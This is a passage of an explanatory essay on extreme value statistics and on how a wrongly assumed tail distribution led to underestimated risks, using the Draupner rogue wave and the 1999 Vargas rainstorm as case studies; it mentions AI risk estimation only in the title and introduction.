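# Tail risks underestimated because the assumed distribution was wrong, and what this implies for AI risk estimates

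## How the probability of an event never yet seen is calculated

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for unusually large or small values, such as the highest flood of a century or the worst trading day of a decade. People use it mostly to estimate the chance of something bigger than anything on record. *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (Coles, 2001) describes a typical task in which engineers have to design a sea wall that will last 100 years, but have perhaps ten years of sea-level readings. They fit a probability distribution to those readings and extend it past the largest one.

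Engineers, hydrologists and bankers have each used such extrapolations to judge an event nearly impossible not long before it happened. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) recounts one fit to rainfall records up to 1998, which implied that a storm like the one that struck the Venezuelan state of Vargas in December 1999 would occur once in 18 million years. Such errors usually come from a wrong assumption about the part of the distribution where there were no data, and rarely from the arithmetic. That assumption can be wrong in several unrelated ways. The same concern now arises for artificial intelligence, because researchers and forecasters have begun to estimate the probability of AI harms that nobody has yet observed.

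### Return periods and tails

The exceedance probability of a level is the chance that a process passes that level in a stated period, usually a year. The return period is usually defined as one divided by the annual exceedance probability, though *Changes in the distribution of observed annual maximum temperatures in Europe* (2021) points out that other definitions exist. A 100-year flood is therefore a flood with a 1% chance each year. The name misleads people, and Smith and Weissman's draft textbook, *Extreme Values*, contrasts the everyday reading (an event that occurs once in N years) with the more precise one (an event that has probability 1/N in any one year). If years are independent of each other, the chance of at least one 100-year flood in 30 years is about 26%. A return period of ten million years means that the chance this year is one in ten million, and is not a claim about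 geological time. The chance will be the same next year only if conditions stay as they are, which is why Coles says that a "1000-year level" makes sense only for a stable process.

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers rare, extreme values. In a thin tail, probability falls exponentially or faster as values get larger, while in a heavy tail it falls more slowly, for instance as a power of the value. Adult heights roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has a thin tail, and nobody is twice as tall as the average person. Insurance losses, by contrast, can have a heavy tail. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by a multinational oil company over 15 years, in which the largest claim made up 26% of the total and the ten largest made up 55%.

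### The distribution of the largest value

To study the tail, statisticians often divide a record into blocks, usually years, and keep only the largest value in each. Suppose the daily values are independent and all come from one distribution, where F(x) is the probability that a single day's value is at most x. The maximum of n days is at most x only if every day's value is, and the probability of that is F(x)^n. In practice nobody knows F, and a small error in estimating it becomes a large one when F(x) is raised to the 365th power for a yearly maximum.

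The way round this is a limit theorem. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down at all as the blocks grow longer, it can settle only into one family, the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV):

$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

The formula holds wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. G(x) is the probability that the year's largest value is at or below x, so the annual exceedance probability is 1 − G(x).

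The location parameter μ fixes roughly where an ordinary year's maximum lies. The scale parameter σ sets how widely the maxima spread from year to year. The shape parameter ξ sets how fast the tail falls. With a shape above zero the tail is heavy, and far out the exceedance probability falls as the power −1/ξ of the size. With a shape below zero the distribution has an upper limit, at μ − σ/ξ, and gives no probability at all to anything beyond it. As the shape approaches zero the formula turns into the Gumbel distribution, which has a thin tail and no upper limit:

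$$G(x) = \exp\left\{-\exp\left[-\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]\right\}$$

Maxima end up in this family for a fairly simple reason, which *Statistics of Extremes* (Davison, 2022) explains using centuries and decades. The largest value in 100 years is also the largest of the ten decadal maxima. So if the maxima of long blocks have settled into some form, the maxima of blocks ten times as long must have that same form, apart from a shift and a stretch. Only the GEV distributions have this property. Their role for maxima resembles that of the normal distribution for averages. Fisher and Tippett published the theorem in 1928, Gnedenko proved it rigorously in 1943, and Jenkinson combined its three types of limit into the single formula above in 1955. *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation* (2026) describes this history.

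Real data often fit the theorem's conditions poorly. Each block must contain many observations, because the GEV is generally exact only in the limit of infinitely large blocks. For normally distributed values, convergence is very slow. Smith and Weissman show that the error of the Gumbel approximation shrinks only like 1/log n, so increasing the block size from 365 observations to 3,650 removes less than a third of it. They also show that a GEV with a slightly negative shape, which implies an upper limit, fits the maxima of normal data better than the Gumbel does, even though the normal distribution has no upper limit. An upper limit in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence that the measured quantity has one.

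The process also has to be stable, with every observation coming from the same distribution. Coles writes that no comparable general theory exists for processes that change over time, and that statisticians instead use the standard model and let its parameters follow a trend. Dependence between observations also has to be limited. Heavy rain today makes heavy rain tomorrow more likely, but this matters little as long as extremes months apart are nearly independent. Such short-range dependence changes the location and scale of the GEV but not its shape, though it makes the GEV a rougher approximation.

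Coles concedes that extending a model to levels nobody has seen takes a leap of faith, but argues that engineers need an answer anyway and that a method with some mathematical rationale is better than one with none. This seems a fair defence of the GEV family as a whole. It does not support any particular value of the shape parameter, which almost entirely determines the estimated probabilities far out in the tail.

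### One record, two tails

Take an invented rain gauge whose annual maxima, in millimetres of rain in a day, follow a GEV with location 50 and scale 20. Two analysts agree on those numbers and disagree about the shape. One uses the Gumbel distribution, with shape 0, and the other uses a shape of 0.2. To find the level with a return period of T years, they set G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solve for x:

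$$x_T = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(-\ln\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right] \quad \text{for } \xi \neq 0$$

$$x_T = \mu - \sigma \ln\left(-\ln\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right) \quad \text{for } \xi = 0$$

For a return period of ten years, the Gumbel distribution gives 50 + 20 × 2.25, or about 95 mm, and the distribution with a shape of 0.2 gives 50 + 100 × 0.57, or about 107 mm.

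| Return period (years) | Level with shape 0 (mm) | Level with shape 0.2 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 58 |
| 10 | 95 | 107 |
| 100 | 142 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 188 | 348 |

These two models are hard to distinguish using a short record. In 40 years of data, the Gumbel model predicts about four years with a maximum above 95 mm and the heavy-tailed model predicts about six, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

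A day with 400 mm of rain lies 17.5 scale units above the location. Under the Gumbel distribution, its annual exceedance probability is very nearly e to the power −17.5, and its return period is about 40 million years. With a shape of 0.2, the square bracket in the GEV formula equals 4.5, so the exceedance probability is about 4.5 to the power −5 and the return period is about 1,850 years. The chance of such a day during a dam's 50-year working life is about one in 800,000 under the Gumbel model and about 2.7% under the heavy-tailed one.

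The gap opens because every further 46 mm divides the probability by ten in the Gumbel tail, while with a shape of 0.2 the probability falls more and more slowly, and from 400 mm the same drop takes roughly another 260 mm. A shape of 0.1 makes the return period of a 400 mm day about 25,000 years, and a shape of −0.2 makes such a day impossible because it limits the daily total to 150 mm.

A model can describe moderately large values well and still give the wrong frequencies for more extreme ones. Davison compares the normal distribution with a close relative, Student's t with 20 degrees of freedom, after matching the two so that each has 5% of its probability more than 1.96 units from the centre. Beyond 3 units, the t distribution has 1.7 times as much probability as the normal. Beyond 5 units it has 58 times as much, and beyond 7 units 130,000 times as much. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks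 Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) raises the same concern about rainfall extremes.

Even decades of data leave the shape uncertain. In Smith and Weissman's examples, the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.10 with 37 years of temperature maxima and 0.06 with 92 years of flood maxima. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so an estimate of 0 from the 37-year record barely excludes a true shape of 0.2, if at all. Liu et al. (2025), in *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, fitted a GEV to 36 years of temperature maxima and also found that the estimated levels depended heavily on the particular sample, with huge uncertainty at long return periods.

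Short rainfall records also bias the estimated shape, which leads to systematic underestimation of extremes, according to *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014). *Battle of extreme value distributions* (Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, 2013), a global survey of daily rainfall, found that the length of the record strongly affects the estimate of the shape, and that the heavy-tailed type of GEV describes the data best. *Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) recounts that hydrologists had adopted the Gumbel distribution as their standard for rainfall despite several reports that it gave extremes that were too low. Coles objects to the older habit of choosing one type at the outset, because every later step then treats the choice as certain. At the invented gauge, an analyst who did this would report 40 million years without learning that 1,850 years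 was also plausible.

### Five sources of error

An estimate of this kind can be wrong for at least five reasons, which are worth distinguishing because more data will fix only some of them.

- Uncertain parameters: the analyst has the right family of distributions, but the record is too short to fix its parameters closely, above all the shape.
- Wrong family: the analyst settles on a form that does not describe the process, such as a thin tail where the real one is heavy, and then no choice of the remaining parameters can repair the model, which statisticians call misspecified.
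- Mixed population: ordinary and extreme events come from different processes, as can happen with rainfall, which *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) traces to convective storms, cold fronts and winds over mountains, so that a record full of ordinary events holds little information about the extremes.
- A changing process: the distribution itself shifts over time, and past frequencies stop being a guide to future ones.
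- Hidden dependence: events that the model treats as separate share a cause, so that they strike together far more often than the product of their separate probabilities would suggest.

Real failures can combine several of these. Smith and Weissman fitted a GEV to the annual maximum temperatures in Kelowna, British Columbia, from 1984 to 2020. The estimated shape was −0.42, which put the upper limit at 39.8°C. On 30 June 2021 Kelowna recorded 44.6°C, which had zero probability under that model. To allow for a changing process, they let the location parameter rise with global mean temperature, which raised the upper limit for 2021 to 41.6°C. Using the regional mean instead raised it to 44.5°C, still just below the recorded temperature. When they also allowed for uncertain parameters, by averaging over the values that the data left plausible, the chance of passing 44.6°C that year was about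 0.35%, or a return period of very roughly 300 years. Nobody could have calculated that figure in 2020, though, because it depends on the regional mean for the summer of 2021, which includes the heatwave.

A changing climate also undermines the return period. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of continental France, uses a distribution that changes from year to year, so a level with a 1% chance of being reached this year may have a quite different chance in ten years. The study omits return levels for that reason. It also warns that temperatures once considered impossible will become possible.

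A confidence interval for a return level reflects only uncertainty about the parameters and is calculated as if the rest of the model were correct, so Coles treats such intervals as lower bounds on the real uncertainty. If the distribution family is wrong, or the events come from more than one population, the interval can be narrow and still miss the true return period by a factor of thousands.

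## The Draupner rogue wave, 1995

On 1 January 1995, a laser on a gas platform in the North Sea recorded a wave with a crest 18.5 m above still water. Under the simplest statistical model of the sea, any one wave in that storm had about a four in a billion chance of a crest that high. Oceanographers had written about such waves for decades, and engineers already used a better model that made this one far less improbable. The crest was even below the height that the platform's designers expected once in 10,000 years. Popular accounts are therefore mostly wrong to present the measurement as the moment when scientists had to accept what sailors had long told them. The simple model described wave heights well, but its tail was too thin to describe crest heights accurately.

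### The linear model of the sea

Oceanographers measure the roughness of the sea by its significant wave height, which is four times the standard deviation of the sea surface's elevation and roughly the mean height of the highest third of the waves. A rogue wave, called a freak wave in older texts, is more than about twice the significant wave height, though some researchers use 2.2 as the multiple. A wave's height is the vertical distance from trough to crest, and its crest height is the distance from the still water level to the crest.

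In 1952 Michael Longuet-Higgins, a British mathematician, worked out how often waves of each size should occur if the sea is a sum of very many independent sine waves. The model is linear, so the waves pass through one another unchanged and their elevations add. *Rogue Waves* (Müller, Garrett and Osborne, 2005) summarises the argument. The elevation at any point is the sum of many small, unrelated contributions, so it follows a normal distribution, and oceanographers call such a sea Gaussian. If the component waves have similar frequencies, the surface looks like a regular train of waves whose height slowly rises and falls. The envelope, a smooth curve through the crests, then follows a Rayleigh distribution, exceeding a level *a* with probability e^(−a²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the surface elevation.

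In the model every trough is as deep as the neighbouring crest is high, so the height H of a wave is twice its crest height C. Writing H_s for the significant wave height, which equals 4σ, gives the two formulas in *Generation mechanism and prediction of an observed extreme rogue wave*:

$$P(H > zH_s) = e^{-2z^2}, \qquad P(C > zH_s) = e^{-8z^2}$$

Each formula gives the chance that a single wave is higher than z times the significant wave height. Both tails are thin because the exponent contains a square, but they still allow for rogue waves. With z equal to 2, the first formula gives one wave in about 3,000, or about one every ten hours in a storm where waves arrive every 12 seconds. *The statistical distribution of the maxima of a random function* (Cartwright and Longuet-Higgins, 1956) extended the theory and applied it to the pitching and rolling of ships as well as to waves.

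### What the laser recorded

The laser pointed down at the sea from Draupner E, an unmanned platform in about 70 m of water between Norway and Scotland. The Norwegian oil company Statoil had installed the platform the previous summer on a new type of foundation, and had added instruments to monitor the foundation during its first winter. Sverre Haver, who made Statoil's estimates of extreme waves, describes the storm in *A Possible Freak Wave Event Measured at the Draupner Jacket* (2004). The significant wave height reached 11 to 12 m just after noon and stayed there until early evening. The system kept only one 20-minute record an hour, so the waves at the platform went unrecorded for two thirds of the storm. Most of the records look ordinary.

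The record from about 15:20 has a significant wave height of 11.9 m and contains one wave close to 26 m high. *Rogue waves and analogies in optics and oceanography* (2019) gives the height as 25.6 m. Haver would have expected the highest wave in such a sea to be about 20 m, occasionally 10 to 15% more, and the highest crest to be about 15 m.

The wave's height was 2.15 times the significant wave height. Under the linear model, the chance that a single wave reaches this ratio is e^−9.2, or about 1 in 10,000. A 20-minute record from the North Sea usually holds about 180 waves, and as few as 100 in a severe storm, according to Olagnon and Kerr's book on rogue waves. A wave this high should therefore appear in roughly one record in every 60 to 100.

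The crest was 1.55 times the significant wave height, and the second formula gives a probability of e to the power −19.3, or about 4 in a billion, for a crest that high. A storm of this strength would have to blow continuously for about 95 years to produce one. The probabilities for the wave's height and its crest differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because in the linear model an 18.5 m crest has to belong to a wave 37 m high. The real wave had a trough only about 7 m deep.

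Statoil's design values held up much better than the linear model did. Its engineers had estimated the 100-year wave height for the area at about 27 m and the 10,000-year crest height at 19.5 m, and the wave reached neither. Haver was surprised that such a crest had occurred in a sea with a significant wave height of 12 m. To estimate a 10,000-year crest, engineers combine the frequency of each sea state with the distribution of crests within it, so most of the chance of an 18.5 m crest should have come from much worse storms. Haver writes elsewhere that when the significant wave height is 18 m, the highest crest in three hours would typically be 18 to 21 m. He put the return period of the actual storm at only about 10 years. The engineers could therefore have been roughly right about the long-run crest height but wrong about which storms were dangerous, though a single wave is little evidence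 either way.

Haver recounts in Olagnon and Kerr's book that in the autumn of 1994 he had to decide whether a scaffold under the deck of one of the Draupner platforms could stay there over the winter. He calculated that the 10,000-year crest would miss it by perhaps 10 cm, and let it stay. On 2 January 1995 the unit operating the platform phoned to tell him that it had experienced a 10,000-year wave. When he saw the laser data later that year, he would have dismissed the crest as a measurement error if he had not already had that report. An analyst who trusts a thin-tailed distribution has good reason to discard observations that contradict it.

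### Why real crests are higher

A sine wave is only a first approximation to a water wave. As waves get steeper, their crests become higher and sharper and their troughs shallower and flatter. The standard correction adds a smaller wave of half the length that travels with the main one, and oceanographers call it a bound wave. For a single regular wave in deep water, with amplitude *a* and wavelength L, the surface becomes

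$$\eta = a\cos\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}ka^2\cos 2\theta, \qquad k = \frac{2\pi}{L}$$

where θ runs from 0 at the crest to π at the trough. Both cosines equal 1 at the crest, so the correction raises it by ½ka². At the trough cos θ is −1 but cos 2θ is again 1, so the correction raises the trough by the same amount and leaves the total height at 2*a*. For a wave 20 m high and 250 m long the correction is about 1.3 m, which gives a crest of 11.3 m and a trough of 8.7 m. Buoy measurements agree with this: Casas-Prat and Holthuijsen (2010), in *Short-term statistics of waves observed in deep water*, found that nonlinear effects altered crest heights and trough depths but not wave heights. The linear model could therefore pass a test on heights and still be badly wrong about crests.

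The second-order model makes this correction for every pair of component waves in a random sea. According to Haver's *Design of offshore structures*, it was the most advanced model that engineers could use for routine design in 2005. Skewness and kurtosis summarise how far the resulting surface departs from a Gaussian one. Skewness measures asymmetry. It is zero for a normal distribution and positive when crests rise further above the mean level than troughs fall below it. Kurtosis measures how much weight lies in the tails and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Haver compared approximate formulas for both with laser measurements from a platform, in seas with significant wave heights of 5 to 13 m, and found reasonable agreement on average. Adding the second-order skewness to a Gaussian sea raised the highest crest in three hours by 15 to 20%. The second-order kurtosis added about 5%, and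 a third-order contribution added a further 2%.

If nonlinear effects make crests 15 to 20% taller, the Draupner crest corresponds to a linear crest of only about 1.3 times the significant wave height. The tail is so steep that the Rayleigh formula gives such a crest a probability of about 450 to 1,500 in a billion, up from 4 in a billion without those effects. With 100 to 180 waves in a 20-minute record, the chance of such a crest is between about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 4,000. Haver's own estimate under the second-order model is about 1 in 10,000 for a 20-minute record and roughly 1 in 1,000 for three hours.

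In *Real world ocean rogue waves explained without the modulational instability* (2016), Fedele, Brennan and colleagues reached a similar result by simulation. They reconstructed the seas in which the Draupner wave and two other rogue waves occurred, and calculated how often a crest would exceed 1.5 times the significant wave height. Such a crest would occur about once in 60 million waves in a Gaussian sea, and about once in 500,000 in a second-order sea.

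Lower crests are common enough to compare these models with observations. A crest is often called rogue if it exceeds 1.25 times the significant wave height. Fedele and colleagues expected about one in 20,000 waves to do so in the three seas they studied, whereas the Gaussian model gives about one in 300,000. They cite an analysis of 122 million waves, mostly from the North Sea, that found 3,649 rogue waves, or about one in 33,000. Another, from the west coast of Ireland, found 13 among 750,873, or about one in 58,000. Both rates are much closer to the second-order figure than to the Gaussian one.

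A wave at Ekofisk, another North Sea platform, tests the models further into the tail. In November 2007 lasers there measured a crest 1.62 times the significant wave height, now known as the Andrea wave. Francesco Fedele, an applied mathematician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes the Ekofisk data in Live Science's *'Rogue waves' can be 65 feet tall, but they aren't 'freak occurrences'*. The data cover nearly 27,500 half-hour records from 2003 to 2020, or about seven million waves at the usual rate. The linear model gives about a 0.6% chance that any of those waves would have a crest as high as Andrea's relative to the significant wave height. If all crests were 15 to 20% taller than the linear model predicts, we would expect one to three such waves. This calculation somewhat overstates how well the second-order model does, since its correction is smaller in gentle seas, but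 the linear model fits the tail very poorly.

The probability also depends on the area of sea considered. In *How rare is the Draupner wave event?*, Janssen (2015) used a high-resolution simulation of the storm by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to estimate the chance of such a wave anywhere in a 10 by 10 km area. The estimate was 0.5% with linear theory and about 13% with nonlinear effects. Janssen measured wave height as twice the height of the envelope, which for Draupner is about 37 m, so these figures concern the exceptional crest more than the trough-to-crest height.

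| Event | Linear model | With nonlinear effects |
|---|---|---|
| One wave as high as Draupner, relative to its sea | 1 in 10,000 | about the same |
| Crest as high as Draupner's in a 20-minute record at one point | about 1 in 2 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| One crest above 1.5 times the significant wave height | 1 in 60 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Draupner's envelope height somewhere in 10 by 10 km | 0.5% | 13% |

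The 13% itself depends on an assumed tail. Janssen's theory departs from measurements once the envelope height passes about 2.5 times the significant wave height, and Draupner's was 3.1 times. To cover waves that high, Janssen attached a tail that falls exponentially with wave height, more slowly than the Rayleigh tail. The evidence for the exponential shape came largely from optics and liquid crystals, where extreme events are far more plentiful than at sea. Adding this tail raised the probability by a factor of three to four. The result also depends on the simulated weather. An older, coarser simulation missed a small storm system near the platform, gave a significant wave height of only 9.4 m, and showed virtually no sign of unusual conditions that afternoon. Janssen adds that no single wave can validate such a calculation.

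### Did scientists deny that such waves existed?

The popular story usually runs from the French explorer Jules Dumont d'Urville to the Draupner wave. Dumont d'Urville reported waves of about 30 m in the 1820s, and the physicist François Arago mocked him for it. Müller and colleagues recount that the cover of *New Scientist* in June 2001 read "No one believed the survivors … until now". Scientific American's *Dangerous Rogue Waves Aren’t Random* still calls Draupner the first hard evidence that rogue waves were real, and Georgia Tech's *Rogue Waves Aren’t Freaks of Nature* calls it the first rogue wave measured in the open ocean.

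Arago's ridicule is poor evidence of what twentieth-century oceanographers thought, because it shows only the view of one eminent physicist more than a century before anyone had a statistical theory of waves. Between the two world wars, the crew of the US Navy tanker *Ramapo* estimated the height of a wave in the Pacific at 34 m by lining up its crest with the foremast and the bridge. Müller and colleagues note that many oceanography textbooks quoted it as the highest wave on record. *Great Sea Waves* (Whitemarsh, 1934), an article on giant waves by a naval officer, appeared in the proceedings of the US Naval Institute.

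Instruments had also recorded huge waves before Draupner. According to Olagnon and Kerr, Laurence Draper of Britain's National Institute of Oceanography went through recordings from North Atlantic weather ships in December 1963. In one from the *Weather Reporter*, made on 12 September 1961 in the aftermath of a hurricane, a wave had gone off the top of the recorder's scale. The institute reconstructed the missing part of the crest and estimated the wave's height at about 20 m. Draper took it as proof that sailors' accounts of enormous waves were credible, and published on "freak" waves in 1964. Cartwright and Longuet-Higgins had written their 1956 paper at the same institute. The linear model put no upper limit on wave height. A rogue wave had also been measured from a North Sea platform before Draupner. Müller and colleagues reproduce a November 1984 record from the Danish Gorm platform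 in which one wave is more than twice the significant wave height.

The *Weather Reporter* case does include a more ordinary failure, the limited range of the ships' recorders. They originally stopped at 15 m. Their makers extended the range to 18 m, which people considered adequate for nine years, but a recorder cannot show how often waves exceed its limit. According to Haver, merchant ship designers made a similar mistake. They often designed for a wave with a 5% chance of occurring each year, and often treated it as a simple sine wave. Haver suspects that many reported freak waves seemed freakish only because people expected waves to be smaller.

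Accounts of the damage have also grown. Scientific American and Georgia Tech both describe heavy equipment thrown across the deck; one adds warped steel supports and the other crumpled railings. Haver remembers hearing of minor damage to equipment on a temporary deck. The load on the platform was less than half what its designers had allowed for. People on the neighbouring platform did not particularly notice the wave, because wind had stopped outdoor work at 15:00.

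Draupner was important because the wave was measured cleanly, from an open structure that hardly disturbed the sea, and separate measurements of the load supported the record. *Rogue waves and analogies in optics and oceanography* dates the systematic study of rogue waves from Draupner, but notes that researchers could build on a large body of earlier theory and experiment.

### A rare wave or a rare kind of wave

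Haver asked whether the Draupner wave was a very rare member of the usual population of waves or a typical member of a very rare population. If it was an extreme member of the usual population, the second-order model already covers such waves, and engineers don't need to change how they design. If another mechanism occasionally produces giant crests, the record mixes populations, as flood records can, and the second-order model doesn't account for the giant crests.

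Haver proposed calling a wave freak for design purposes only if it is an outlier from what the second-order model produces. The category therefore depends on the model used, and some freak waves will become ordinary extremes as engineers adopt better models.

Haver then tried to answer the question using three records from the storm, taken at 14:20, 15:20 and 16:20. If the second-order model is right, removing the second-order part of each record should leave a Gaussian sea with crests that follow the Rayleigh distribution. At 14:20 and 16:20 the remaining crests came close to that distribution, with a slightly heavier upper tail. At 15:20 most of the crests fitted it very well, but the upper tail departed sharply. Only 2 of about 180 crests caused the departure, and Haver concedes that chance could explain it. One extreme event is not enough to tell whether it came from the tail of one distribution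 or the middle of another. Years later he still considered the question open.

Mixing different sea states can also produce a heavier tail, without any special mechanism. Müller and colleagues imagine a record in which the variance of the sea surface is three times as large in the second half as in the first, and wave heights in each half follow the Rayleigh distribution. An analyst who treats the whole record as one steady sea would expect a wave above 2.2 times the significant wave height once in 16,000 waves, but the true rate is once in 1,300. Nearly all of the large waves come from the rougher half, but the analyst could mistake the excess for evidence of a new kind of wave.

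Haver also estimated how common freak conditions would have to be before they mattered to a designer. He considered a hypothetical steel platform in a storm with a significant wave height of 17.9 m, which is expected about once in 10,000 years in the northern North Sea, and varied the fraction of such storms in which a freak wave could develop. A fraction of 0.5% made no practical difference to the platform's safety. At 5% freak waves could be a concern, and at about 20% they became very important. Based on two or three decades of looking at wave records, Haver thought the true fraction was unlikely to exceed 1%, and concluded that freak waves were probably not a problem for design.

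But those records come from milder seas than those that would destroy the platform. Haver acknowledges that the conclusion assumes freak waves do not become more likely in storms worse than any yet observed. He doubts that collecting more data would settle this and recommends studying the physics.

### The dispute over modulational instability

The leading candidate for an additional mechanism was modulational instability. In the 1960s the fluid dynamicist Brooke Benjamin and his student Jim Feir found that they could not keep a train of identical waves regular in a tank. Slight variations grew, and some waves became larger by taking energy from their neighbours. Two waves of the main frequency ω can interact with a weak one at ω − δ to produce a new one at ω + δ, which then strengthens the wave at ω − δ. Because four waves take part, oceanographers also call this a four-wave interaction.

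Self-focusing works best when the waves are steep and have nearly the same frequency and direction, according to the review of the theory in *Extreme (Rogue) Waves* (2026). Waves in the open sea travel in many directions, unlike those in a narrow tank, so their energy disperses before much of it can gather in one crest. In 2004 Haver still favoured self-focusing as the explanation for Draupner, but admitted that nobody knew when or why it would start.

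Fedele has long been sceptical of the instability's role. In the 2016 simulations by Fedele and colleagues, adding third-order effects, which include the instability, made almost no difference to how often high crests occurred in any of the three rogue seas. In the Draupner record, the average water level under the great crest was higher than its surroundings, but the theory predicts a dip and the simulation produced one. Fedele and colleagues obtained a rise only when they simulated two seas crossing at right angles. Haver's analysis of the record had also pointed to two separate wave systems that day.

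Stronger evidence came from the Ekofisk records, which Sagi Knobler, Fedele and three colleagues analysed in *Effects of bound-wave asymmetry on North Sea rogue waves* (July 2025; full citation in SciTechDaily). According to Georgia Tech, they found no evidence of modulational instability in the rogue waves. They attributed the largest waves to ordinary waves that happened to coincide, and found that bound waves added another 15 to 20% to the height. *On the shape and likelihood of oceanic rogue waves* had already described a growing consensus around this explanation.

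Janssen argues that the instability plays a role, but a limited one, and differs little from the 2015 study on Draupner itself. The 2015 study concluded that the instability was unlikely to have played a dominant part, because the waves came from too many directions and the water was too shallow. In *Review of Freak Wave Research at ECMWF* (2025), Janssen separates effects that are always present in steep seas, such as bound waves, from strong four-wave interactions, which Janssen calls "really rare" because they need waves of nearly the same frequency and direction. Together, these nonlinear effects make extreme waves two to three times more likely on average, and about ten times more likely in cases such as Draupner.

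The best evidence for the instability at sea comes from the Southern Ocean. In *Observations of Rogue Seas in the Southern Ocean*, Toffoli, Alberello, Onorato and colleagues (2024) filmed the surface with a pair of cameras to reconstruct its shape. While strong wind was building the waves, the tails were much heavier than bound waves can explain, and four-wave interactions accounted for the difference. Once the waves were fully developed, the statistics returned to normal. Amin Chabchoub, an oceanographer at Kyoto University, told Buchanan (2024) that the result is evidence for a mechanism that makes extreme waves more frequent there when the wind is blowing.

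The North Sea and Southern Ocean results are compatible, because a mechanism that operates only while young waves grow under strong wind could be absent from, or undetectable in, 18 years of records from one platform and still dominate the tail elsewhere. Data from the Philippine Sea are harder to interpret. *Nonlinear Fourier classification of 663 rogue waves measured in the Philippine Sea* found that about 75% of the rogue waves showed the pattern of stable, ordinary waves, but 91% of those higher than 15 m showed patterns associated with nonlinear focusing. Every record the researchers examined that had a maximum wave above 14 m but no rogue wave also showed these patterns, which suggests that they accompany big, steep seas in general and do not by themselves distinguish rogue waves.

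Overall, the evidence favours the second-order model for most rogue waves, probably including Draupner. But it does not establish Haver's assumption that freak waves are no more common in the worst storms, because the instability is most likely to develop in steep seas under strong wind.

### Norway's check on the 10,000-year load

Norwegian rules let designers proceed while the tail remains uncertain by requiring offshore structures to pass two checks. For the first, engineers calculate the load with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year, multiply it by a safety factor of 1.3, and show that the structure can carry the result under cautious assumptions about the strength of its parts. For the second, they calculate the load with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year and show that the structure would survive it with at most some local damage.

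The first check works if the load rises smoothly as waves become rarer, because a 30% margin above the 100-year load then also covers much rarer waves. It can fail if the load jumps. Haver's hypothetical platform has a deck 23 m above the water. When a crest is just below the deck, each extra metre of height adds about 5 meganewtons to the load, but once it strikes the deck, each metre adds 16. The 100-year load doesn't reflect this change because the 100-year crest is 17.1 m high, well below the deck. The second check requires designers to consider waves high enough to reach the deck.

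Norway was unusual in requiring this check when Haver wrote in 2005. Shipbuilders usually ignored loads that rare, and the international offshore industry was reluctant to adopt the check, often arguing that estimates of 10,000-year loads are very uncertain. Haver agreed that they are, but replied that skipping the calculation does not remove the uncertainty. This seems right. The check is useful even with a rough estimate, because it can expose a structure that would fail abruptly a little beyond its design load. *Extreme (Rogue) Waves* reports that discussions about adapting design standards for ships and offshore structures were still going on in 2026.

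The check still relies on a model for the height of the 10,000-year crest. For Haver's platform, the second-order model gives 22.0 m. An engineer who used the linear model would get a crest about 3 to 4 m lower and could set the deck that much lower. The platform would then pass both checks, even though the real 10,000-year wave would hit its deck.

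## The Vargas rainstorm in Venezuela, 1999

On 15 December 1999, 410.4 mm of rain fell at Maiquetía airport, on the Venezuelan coast near Caracas, almost three times the previous daily record there. Under a Gumbel distribution fitted to the earlier annual maxima, so much rain in a day would be expected about once every 17.6 million years. The Gumbel distribution was still the usual choice for extreme rainfall in 1999, whereas engineers had already improved on the model that made the Draupner wave look nearly impossible. Two statisticians later reanalysed the records from before the storm and estimated about a one-in-three chance of such a day within 50 years.

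### The storm and its toll

The state of Vargas is a narrow strip of coast below steep mountains. About 200 mm of rain fell there on 2 and 3 December, according to USGS's *Natural hazards on alluvial fans*. The main storm followed on 14 to 16 December. *Dragon-kings* (2012) gives the airport's daily totals as 120, 410.4 and 290 mm. Until then, the wettest day since 1961 had brought 140 mm. USGS puts the three-day total at 911 mm, about 90 mm more than the sum of those daily figures. The rain set off thousands of landslides, and floods and debris flows (fast-moving mixtures of water, mud and boulders) buried towns along the coast.

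Nobody knows how many people died. *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling* (Coles and Pericchi, 2003) estimates 30,000, and USGS gives 19,000. *Geomorphic effects and sediment flux of large debris flows and flash floods* (Larsen and Wieczorek, 2006) gives 15,000 and puts the damage at about US$2 billion. Media estimates ranged from 1,000 to 80,000, according to *One Thousand, Ten Thousand, Fifty Thousand Dead* (Caracas Chronicles, 2019). The evidence was so scarce that the anthropologist Rogelio Altez had to compare lists of the dead and missing with survivors' testimony and population figures from before and after the storm.

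The figure of 17.6 million years comes from an analysis written in 2000 that used annual maxima up to 1998. It is a reconstruction of what the standard method implied, not a forecast published before the storm. Under a Gumbel distribution, it places 410.4 mm about 16.7 scale units above the location parameter, much like the 400 mm day at the invented gauge. *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* reports that no diagnostics had indicated that the Gumbel model fitted the annual maxima badly.

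### From 17.6 million years to 130

Coles and Pericchi left the storm out of their data and changed the analysis in four ways. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) gives the return periods that show how much each change matters.

| Model, fitted to data from before the storm | Return period of 410.4 mm (years) | Chance in 50 years |
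|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, best-fitting parameters | 17,600,000 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Gumbel, averaged over parameters | 2,170,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| GEV, best-fitting parameters | 4,280 | 1.2% |
| GEV, averaged over parameters | 660 | 7% |
| Daily data, averaged over parameters | 260 | 18% |
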